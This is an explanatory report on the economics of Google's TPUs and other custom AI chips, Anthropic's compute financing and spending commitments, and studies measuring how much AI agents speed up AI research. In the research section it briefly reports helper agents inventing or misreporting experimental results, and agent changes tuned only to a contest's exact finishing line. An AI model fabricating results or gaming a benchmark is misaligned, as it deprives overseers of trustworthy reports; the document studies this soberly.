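Patel and colleagues also calculate savings of up to 52% for Anthropic, assuming that it uses TPUs more efficiently than Nvidia's chips. They compare a TPU rented at an estimated $1.60 an hour and running at 40% of its peak with Nvidia's GB300 running at 30%. On their figures, the TPU would break even with the GB300 at 19%. If both chips ran at 30%, Anthropic's saving would shrink to about 37% (1 − 19/30). They assume the higher figure for the TPU because Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers and Nvidia's advertised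 peak speeds are hard to sustain. Blackwell chips reached only 70–80% of peak even in tests meant to push them to the limit. But they had no measurement of what Anthropic achieves on TPUs, so the 40% is their judgement.

### The test of September 2026

Ibarra and colleagues published what they describe as the first third-party results for serving a language model on Ironwood. They ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300. At 100 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost about $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. This made Ironwood 19% cheaper than the B200 and 34% cheaper than the B300.

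The token speeds in this test were measured, but the hourly costs come from SemiAnalysis's own model, whose details are behind a paywall. When each user received only 20 tokens per second, Ironwood processed about 5% more tokens per chip than the B200 and delivered 50% more tokens per dollar, so most of its advantage must have come from a lower hourly cost. Combining the published results with SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.03 an hour for Google's own use gives a rough estimate of $1.21 an hour for an outside buyer of Ironwood, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300.

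At 100 tokens per second, those costs imply that Ironwood processed about 14% fewer tokens than the B200. Ironwood was slower but still cheaper, as in the invented example. But renting a B200 on Ornn's market that September cost about $6.75 an hour, nearly four times the reconstructed cost of owning one. For a company that rents, cloud prices during a shortage may matter more than either chip's cost of ownership.

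The result also depends on how quickly users want their answers. Across most of the range Ibarra and colleagues tested, Nvidia's chips were faster and Ironwood was ahead only on cost. At a typical response time of 20 seconds, its cost advantage over the B200 fell to 8%, and at about 30 seconds the B200 was cheaper. At the setting where Ironwood saved the most, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first word, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

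Some of the test's conditions favoured the TPU. All three chips used 8-bit numbers, which removed Nvidia's advantage in 4-bit arithmetic. This was a fair way to keep the quality of the answers equal, but a customer who can accept 4-bit quality would probably do better with Nvidia. The B300 was at the greatest disadvantage, because its buyers pay partly for faster 4-bit work and it was hardly faster than the B200 at 8 bits.

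The test also left out disaggregated serving, in which some chips process users' prompts while others generate the answers. Google has used this method internally for years, but its software for outside customers did not yet have a well-optimised version. When Ibarra and colleagues ran Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, with this method and Ironwood without it, the Nvidia system delivered about 30% more performance per dollar in the middle of the range. They expect Google to close this gap within months.

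Google also picked the model and spent hundreds of engineering hours tuning software for it. Ibarra and colleagues think it makes sense for Google to start with models that suit its chips, but the result may not hold for models like gpt-oss that fit the grid badly.

An independent test of an older TPU, the v6e, had a very different result. In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that the chip delivered about a fifth of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that the test used months-old software that Google had not finished optimising, and a list price of $2.70 an hour that no large customer pays. Both objections are reasonable for a company the size of Anthropic, but a small customer in 2025 might have had to use that software and pay close to that price.

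Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia responded publicly to the attention TPUs received that month by saying it remained well ahead of its competitors. That can be true of speed even if TPUs cost less per token.

Newer Nvidia chips could also change the ranking. SemiAnalysis warned in 2025 that a future Rubin system might cost less to use than TPU 8 even for Google's internal work, according to The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30% on Nvidia*. By September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues expected the 8i to be competitive with Rubin. Both are forecasts, and the second was made before SemiAnalysis had tested the 8i.

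### Moving software from CUDA

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming library that runs on Nvidia's GPUs through Nvidia's CUDA software. To use TPUs, they have traditionally had to either rewrite their code in JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, or use PyTorch/XLA, a translation layer that Google introduced in 2020.

PyTorch/XLA was unpopular. In *Introducing TorchTPU*, Simpson (2026) explains that developers had to modify their code to mark which parts to compile, then wait a long time for the compiler. They also couldn't run a program one operation at a time, which is how PyTorch users normally look for bugs. A few research teams at Meta used PyTorch/XLA from 2020, but it never spread through the company, and Meta cancelled its TPU contracts in 2023.

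Google and Meta have since built a replacement, TorchTPU, which Google released as open source in October 2026. In the simplest case, a developer changes the word "cuda" to "tpu" in one line of code. The TorchTPU team checked that this works for the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Simpson cautions that this change alone won't get the best speed from a TPU, because a model written for GPUs may have dimensions or operations that are poorly suited to TPUs.

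Reaching a TPU's full speed often takes custom kernels, small programs that engineers tune by hand for the most common calculations. Changing the size of the blocks that a kernel worked on made one small Qwen model generate text 49% faster. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that tuning takes weeks for a model that fits the grid, and that a model that doesn't fit needs new kernels just to match Nvidia's chips.

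Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) reports Google's best training result so far, 52% utilisation on Qwen 3 8B. That is higher than the 40% Patel and colleagues assumed for Anthropic, so their assumption is achievable. But it is Google's own figure for a model with only 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model spread over thousands of chips may reach lower utilisation. Reinforcement learning is one of the main uses of compute, and TorchTPU's connection to VeRL, a popular tool for it, was still a preview at release. That could hold back outside developers.

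Moving software to TPUs costs about the same for a hundred chips as for a hundred thousand, which favours large buyers. If a company spends $20 million on porting and then saves $0.50 per chip-hour, it needs 40 million chip-hours to recover the cost. That would take about 17 days with 100,000 chips and 46 years with 100. A large laboratory can easily justify hiring TPU specialists, whereas a start-up may be better off with GPUs even if they cost much more per hour. TorchTPU matters most to companies in between, because it makes trying TPUs cheap.

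### Other custom accelerators

Amazon's Trainium is the other custom accelerator that a frontier lab clearly uses on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that the Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana campus were equivalent to about 40% of Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues report that TPUs and Trainium together handled most of the training and inference for Claude Opus 4.5. Each Trainium2 has only about two-thirds of the rated performance of an H100, so Amazon compensates by using many of them. To address the software problem, Amazon released a public test version of TorchNeuron, its PyTorch software for Trainium, in the same month that Google released TorchTPU, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026).

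Microsoft has made less progress with its own accelerator, Maia. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues described the company's chip programme as struggling. They argued that this left Microsoft earning mediocre returns from renting out other companies' chips, while Google could make better margins on TPUs.

OpenAI is developing an accelerator with Broadcom, but Epoch AI's compute estimate for 2025 does not include it. The estimate assumes that OpenAI uses Nvidia chips, and it still roughly matches the company's cloud spending. Once OpenAI's own chips are running, later estimates will have to count them separately.

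## What custom chips have changed for the laboratories that use them

Custom chips have lowered Google's costs, given other laboratories a second source of compute and probably improved their bargaining position with Nvidia. They have done much less to end the shortage, because they are made in the same factories as Nvidia's chips.

### A lower bill for Google

Google trains and serves Gemini on its own TPUs. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that useful computing work costs Google about 38% less on its Ironwood TPU than on Nvidia's GB200, so a given budget buys about 1.6 times as much (1 / 0.62). This saving is large, but it is equivalent to only about four months of growth at the 2025 rate, when the five leading laboratories' combined compute grew about fourfold.

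Google still spends heavily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, made $51.4 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the year before, and had negative free cash flow.

Now that other companies want TPUs, Google gives up possible sales when it keeps them for DeepMind's research, and it gives up more revenue as demand grows. Alphabet told investors that TPU sales contributed meaningfully to the growth of Google Cloud, whose revenue doubled in a year, but it didn't say how much they contributed. It expects to record most of the revenue from its TPU sales agreements in 2027, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips*.

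### A second source for Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to one million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google* reported that the deal would add more than a gigawatt of capacity by the end of 2026. Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.4 gigawatts, if OpenAI's leaked memo is right. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

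Estimates of how many gigawatts of chips Anthropic will get from Broadcom vary widely. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts the April agreement at about 3.5 gigawatts. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* reports that Anthropic accounts for about half of the 32 gigawatts that Broadcom expects to sell through the start of 2028, or about 16. Anthropic's leases total $161.2 billion. Its first TPU financing cost $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt, and at that price the leases would cover about five gigawatts, which is closer to the lower estimate. Broadcom may be counting chips that Anthropic has ordered but not yet leased.

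OpenAI's plans are less certain. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported in October 2026, from one unnamed source, that the company intended to buy TPUs. A source then told Bloomberg the same but added that the terms were not final, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips as part of its AI build-out*. OpenAI and Google declined to comment. However, OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead work on making its frontier models run well on TPUs, for both training and inference, so it seems to be planning more than a trial.

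OpenAI is also about to start using Jalapeño, the accelerator it designed with Broadcom. The two companies plan to install 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators by the end of 2029, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips*. But a design gives OpenAI no compute until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has room for them, which helps explain why OpenAI would also buy from Google.

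Oracle, a cloud provider that competes with Google, announced in October that it would offer both eighth-generation TPUs. Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*, describes this as the first time a rival cloud will have TPUs. Customers will be able to rent them without using Google Cloud, though Google will still earn money on the chips. Oracle's service and Anthropic's April agreement don't start until 2027, so much of this second source still exists only as contracts.

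### Did TPUs save OpenAI 30%?

In 2025 SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips simply because TPUs gave it an alternative, and The Decoder repeated the claim in a headline. SemiAnalysis got the figure by counting Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a discount on the chips, not from an invoice. It reasoned that Nvidia invests in its biggest customers instead of charging them less because it wants to keep its prices and profit margins high.

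Nvidia gets shares in return for its investment, though, so OpenAI saves money only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for them. The investment also seems too small to explain a 30% saving. According to Parekh, Nvidia's chief executive wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. A 30% saving on that would be $180 billion, but Nvidia has invested only tens of billions in OpenAI.

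It is also hard to show that TPUs were the reason. OpenAI started renting TPUs in 2025, Nvidia then offered it a new deal, and OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. That sequence fits the claim, but OpenAI was also dealing with AMD and developing its own chip, and Nvidia had other reasons to invest in a fast-growing customer. TPUs probably improved OpenAI's bargaining position, but nobody has shown by how much.

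The evidence is clearer that chip suppliers now compete by offering credit. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips. Broadcom gives Anthropic similar support. TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026) quotes Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, as saying that Nvidia was committing a massive amount of its balance sheet and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit".

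### How Anthropic pays for its TPUs

Anthropic leases many of its TPUs for five years at a time. The $161.2 billion total is the rent on these leases before interest. It seems to include $125.2 billion for equipment in Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners will build and manage data centres for Anthropic. The first TPU financing probably accounts for the remaining $36 billion, since it was close to that size.

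Anthropic can postpone some of the rent. Under a March 2026 agreement, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, or promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes can only cover rent, and their 9% interest is added to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and left the note outstanding for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

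The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The same $1 billion would then grow to $1.90 billion. The loan would therefore cost more when Anthropic was less able to repay it. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which would dilute other shareholders. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its share offering, and it may not need to, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

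Outside lenders provide most of the money to buy the equipment by funding a leasing company, as in the first TPU deal. In October 2026 the investment company Blackstone and three banks announced a $63 billion financing for another such company, with deliveries starting in 2027. Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Sees Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) points out that the financing moved part of an existing obligation to a new owner and did not add to Anthropic's rent.

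If Anthropic stops paying and the lenders sell the equipment, Broadcom has to make up any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the amount still owed. For example, if Anthropic owes $100 and the equipment sells for $60, Broadcom pays $12.50. Broadcom estimates that it could owe up to $43 billion once all the equipment is in place.

This protects the senior lenders, who get their money back first. The junior lenders, who provide about $18 billion of the $63 billion, have no such promise. Blackstone's funds took half of the junior debt at a yield above 10%. In the first TPU deal, Broadcom supported 87% of the debt, and the unsupported remainder yielded 8.5%. Lenders will therefore still fund Anthropic's chips without full protection, but they now charge more.

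News from late November was also mixed. Investors put about $44 billion into a separate financing for SpaceX to buy Nvidia chips and related equipment. But the Bank of England reported that some private lenders wanted to sell part of their AI and data-centre holdings because they had so much money invested in them.

### Who else would want the chips

Lenders also have to consider who would rent the TPUs if Anthropic could not. Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are riskier in this respect than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies can use them. Almost any AI developer can use a GPU, but a developer that takes over a TPU may have to adapt its software.

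Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, thinks lenders underestimate the value of used chips. He compares the chips to Spirit Airlines' planes, which found new operators after the airline stopped flying. The comparison fits GPUs better than TPUs, but the market for TPUs is growing. OpenAI's plans, Oracle's service and Google's new PyTorch software should make it easier to find a second user for TPUs.

As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic pays equal rent each period and stops after two years of a five-year lease. Ignoring interest, it still owes 60% of the original cost, and Broadcom's guarantee covers 72.5% of that, or 43.5% of the original cost. If chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, a two-year-old chip should be worth about 45% of its original price (1 / 1.49²). Selling the chips would then just cover the guaranteed amount.

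If TPUs sold for a fifth less than that, they would fetch 36% of their original cost, and Broadcom would owe a shortfall of 7.5% of that cost. On $63 billion of equipment, Broadcom would owe about $4.7 billion, far below its maximum. In either case, the junior lenders would lose nearly everything still owed to them.

The result depends most on why Anthropic stopped paying. If it had lost customers to a competitor during a shortage, someone else would probably want the chips, and even old ones might sell well, given that H100 rents are rising. If demand for AI had collapsed, both TPUs and GPUs would be hard to rent out. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says guarantees like Broadcom's may reduce the risk to each lender while concentrating it in the wider financial system.

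### Why the totals differ

Reports in autumn 2026 gave very different totals for Anthropic's spending commitments. The lowest, $518 billion across six suppliers, came from a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. CNA carried the report in September as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) puts the total at $542–567 billion, made up of $417 billion in signed contracts and $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on more TPU capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic can't easily cancel its contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, which total $413.7 billion in the Reuters report. The $417 billion is close to that total, so it probably leaves out the SpaceX deal, which Anthropic can end at 90 days' notice.

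Journalists and commentators calculated the totals of about $800 billion themselves, because Anthropic blacked out its own total in the October filing. Downing and thezvi both give roughly that figure, and MarketWatch gives $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that MarketWatch combined firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

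Anthropic published its own total, $895.4 billion, on 2 November. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives the best breakdown. The table compares the three totals in billions of dollars. The middle column is reconstructed from amounts in press reports, which add up exactly to MarketWatch's figure.

| Commitment | $518bn | $807bn | $895.4bn |
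|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | 121.3 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Broadcom leases | 161.2 | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| SpaceX | 84.5 | 120.5 | 120.5 |
| AMD | 20.0 | 20.0 | Not listed separately |
| Nscale and Lambda | Not included | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| TPU capacity from 2028–31 | Not included | 150.0 | Not included |
| Everything else | Not included | Not included | About 252 |

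Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies. The last row is Anthropic's total minus the amounts for the named suppliers. Much of that remainder may be for data centres, since some of the commitments run until 2045.

By 10 November the total had risen to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to start using between 2028 and 2031 would bring it to more than $1 trillion. But $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions such as financing and permits, or is in contracts that allow early termination, and excluding it leaves about $682 billion.

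About half of the $895.4 billion is due after 2030. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, an annual rate of $40 billion, so the contracts imply that its spending will grow by roughly 75% before any new purchases.

### More chips, or the same chips for different buyers?

TPUs are already a large part of the world's supply of AI compute. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply that the whole industry sold an average of about 3.3 million H100-equivalents per quarter in 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have reached about 9 million by the third quarter of 2026, and TPUs would account for a little over a fifth of them.

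But TPUs need the same TSMC wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's GPUs, as well as data centres and electricity. When any of these is fully booked, making more TPUs can mean making fewer GPUs.

Suppose the world's packaging lines can handle 100 batches of chips a month. Nvidia uses 70 and gets 10 units of compute from each, while Google uses 30 for its TPUs and gets 9 from each, for a total of 970 units. If 20 batches move from Nvidia to Google, the TPU share of compute rises from 28% to 47%, but the total falls slightly, to 950. If Google could get 11 units from each batch, the same move would raise the total from 1,030 to 1,050. These numbers are invented, but they show how TPUs can gain a large share of the market while total supply hardly changes.

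Broadcom's forecasts suggest that it will take a larger share of the packaging lines, at the expense of Nvidia or other chip companies. It expects revenue from AI chips to double from about $58 billion in its 2026 financial year to about $115 billion in 2027, then double again. Industry estimates of packaging capacity imply average growth of about 58% in 2027. If Broadcom's revenue per wafer stays the same, its share has to grow by about a quarter to meet its 2027 forecast.

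Custom chips could still increase supply in other ways. A design that gets more useful work from each wafer, memory stack or watt adds compute even if factories don't expand. Orders from Google and Broadcom may also persuade TSMC and memory makers to expand sooner, though new factories take years to build. Google is also backing the loans for Anthropic's five new data centres, which helps add room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment, according to Epoch AI. In 2026, however, chips were scarcer than places to put them.

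So far, TPUs have not ended the shortage, even for the companies with the best access to them. Google is renting GPUs from SpaceX. Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the quarter when TPU shipments doubled. It has also committed up to $206 billion to renting Nvidia chips from SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, more than the rent on its Broadcom leases. A laboratory that could get all the TPUs it wanted at a lower cost would have little reason to rent so many GPUs. Still, the shortage might have been worse without TPUs, at least for Anthropic.

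### Renting from competitors

Anthropic depends on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for compute, but they also invest in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own compute needs first or learn about its plans from what it orders, Forlini reports. Google and AMD link some of their funding for Anthropic to equipment leases or installations, and Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the partners in a $26 billion share purchase planned alongside its public offering.

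The contracts offer Anthropic some protection, but it has to pay Google and Amazon even for capacity it doesn't use, and it can cancel the Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them. The SpaceX contract is easier to leave, but this could also hurt Anthropic. Under the original contract from May 2026, either side could leave at 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. If SpaceX still has that right, it could take back capacity that will soon cost $9.3 billion a quarter.

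Using several kinds of chip reduces the damage that any one supplier can do. Anthropic has spent years developing software that divides its work among Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Google can do little harm by raising its prices if Anthropic can move the work to other chips, but this requires another supplier with chips to spare. Anthropic Direct should also make the company less dependent on the big clouds over time, but it will use many TPUs, so Anthropic will still rely on chips that Google designs with Broadcom.

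## What AI systems contribute to AI research

AI systems now write most of the new code at Anthropic, but outside tests have found much smaller gains in research itself. AI is far better at some kinds of research work than at others.

### One research cycle

Suppose a researcher at Larkfield, the invented laboratory, wants to make training cheaper. She has to come up with an idea, write code to try it out, run an experiment, interpret the results and decide what to do next.

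AI can help come up with research ideas. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents' first hypotheses were similar to those of people who had already spent months on the same questions. At Anthropic, people still choose which problems to work on.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. A separate Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs, and engineers review the code too. Anthropic estimates that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

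Agents can also start experiments, manage the chips and fix crashes. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. If an experiment has a numerical goal, such as a shorter training time, a program can check the result.

An AI system's interpretation of results is harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results. The main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. People still make most of the decisions about what to do next. Anthropic thinks humans are better, for now, at choosing problems, judging which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

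### Timing developers with and without AI

Randomized trials are the most reliable way to find out whether AI saves time. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to an update on the research (METR, 2026). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by 40 percentage points on average, believing it had made them about 20% faster.

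That result is now mainly of historical interest because coding agents have improved a lot since. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower, so both ranges include no effect.

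The true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours alone. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup and is redesigning the study.

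Even a perfect version would cover only ordinary software development. AI researchers also write code, but they spend much of their time on experiments whose outcome nobody knows in advance.

### When people become better value than agents

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to AI research. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants reduced the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, and some of their methods have been used in much larger models. By then, METR (2026) had counted four recent records that contestants credited to AI agents.

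In July 2026, METR (2026) used the contest to introduce the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value for money on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones. The agent's costs include both running the model and using chips for experiments.

To estimate the human effort involved, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. The contestants had spent about 140 hours on a combined improvement of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. An AI model's estimates of the effort behind every record gave a similar figure after METR corrected them for being too low. METR's final estimate was 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

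METR then gave agents up to $10,000 and five days each to beat a record from March 2026. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their apparent gains came from random variation in training time and disappeared when METR timed the programs again. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 one of about 1%, each equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

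The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the cost of the human work, because the contestants' hours leave out general thinking and the research by other people that inspired them. A higher human cost would make the agents look better by comparison. But even the largest figure in the table is small compared with the $250,000 that METR estimates people have put into the contest.

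Even when an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it ten times doesn't produce ten times the gain, because agents tend to find the same easy improvements and then get stuck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only 50–60% of the speedup. He rejected changes that worked only because they suited the contest's exact finishing line. But he admired one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data that the agent found by studying its own timing logs.

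The agents also used a lot of compute. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, although METR blames this partly on its own set-up, which gave each agent constant access to 32 chips. The human contestants mostly tested ideas on a single chip, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That may be true of a model that trains in two minutes, but it may not hold for frontier models, where a single test can cost millions of dollars.

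METR tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do much better. METR also doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic has trained its models on this contest. If either has, its agents would look more capable than they are on unfamiliar problems.

### Six days on an open question

A speedrun has a fixed goal and is scored by time. Much AI research has no fixed goal or automatic score, so Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that lack an automatic score. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data.

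An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for chips. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave it a 2 for the first paper and a 1 for the second, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the test, nine of eleven expert collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents did better than that.

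The two agents' research judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours because of small tests, and then argued that no solution of that kind existed. One of the human authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

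The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The result could still mean that AI is better at judging research than at doing it. If so, a laboratory could use the AI reviewer's verdicts to train better AI researchers, the way reinforcement learning has improved models at mathematics and coding.

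Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, both from OpenAI. The agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one at a larger scale. The resulting paper had many of the same faults as before.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

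Still, the method has advantages over sending AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers. A developer can submit many papers and publicise only those that are accepted. Conference decisions also involve a lot of luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

### What people report about their own work

Surveys cover more people, but they measure what people believe. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI had changed their work. The typical answer was that AI let them do tasks three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

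The speedup AI gives on a task can differ from the value it adds, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but the chart may matter little to the project. METR considers value the better guide to how much faster research is going.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial worked more slowly with AI. The two groups were different, but the developers in the trial had also believed that AI was helping them. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their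 gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

Anthropic's research staff gave higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The question covered projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have reduced the problem of extra, less useful jobs. They also had a stronger model than most people in METR's survey and may be better at using it. But Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, and its employees have an obvious reason to believe in the product.

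### Laboratories' own figures

The laboratories have better access to evidence than anyone else, but they choose which figures to publish. The first three measures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the other two in September 2026.

| Measure | Result | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | More than 80% by Claude | Lines that Anthropic accepts into its codebase | Treats every line as equally important |
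| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines that a typical engineer merges per day | More lines need not mean more progress |
| Open-ended coding sessions | 76% success | Sessions in which Claude clearly did the job without corrections | Another copy of Claude judges success |
| Research that Claude "leads" | 26% | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision | Anthropic's own models do the rating |
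| OpenAI's "research intern" | Goal reached | Well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI defined the goal and measured the result |

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in a note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. A gain of that size would be at or above the top of the range in METR's survey.

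The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If the rating method stayed the same, this is a large change in how Anthropic works. But the share can also rise because Claude takes on many small jobs that nobody would have done before, so Claude may account for less than 26% of the progress. OpenAI's milestone still leaves people to set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human help.

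Anthropic has also published three tests that resemble experiments. In one, it gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

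Opus 4.8 gained 1.5% in the NanoGPT contest, compared with the 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test. The results came from different models, but the different starting points probably explain more of the gap. Anthropic's program leaves a lot of room for improvement, while people had already spent two years speeding up the contest program. A frontier laboratory's main training code has also had years of attention, so it is probably more like the contest program. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure doesn't represent a real-world training speedup. The test is better evidence that Anthropic's newer models are much better than its older ones.

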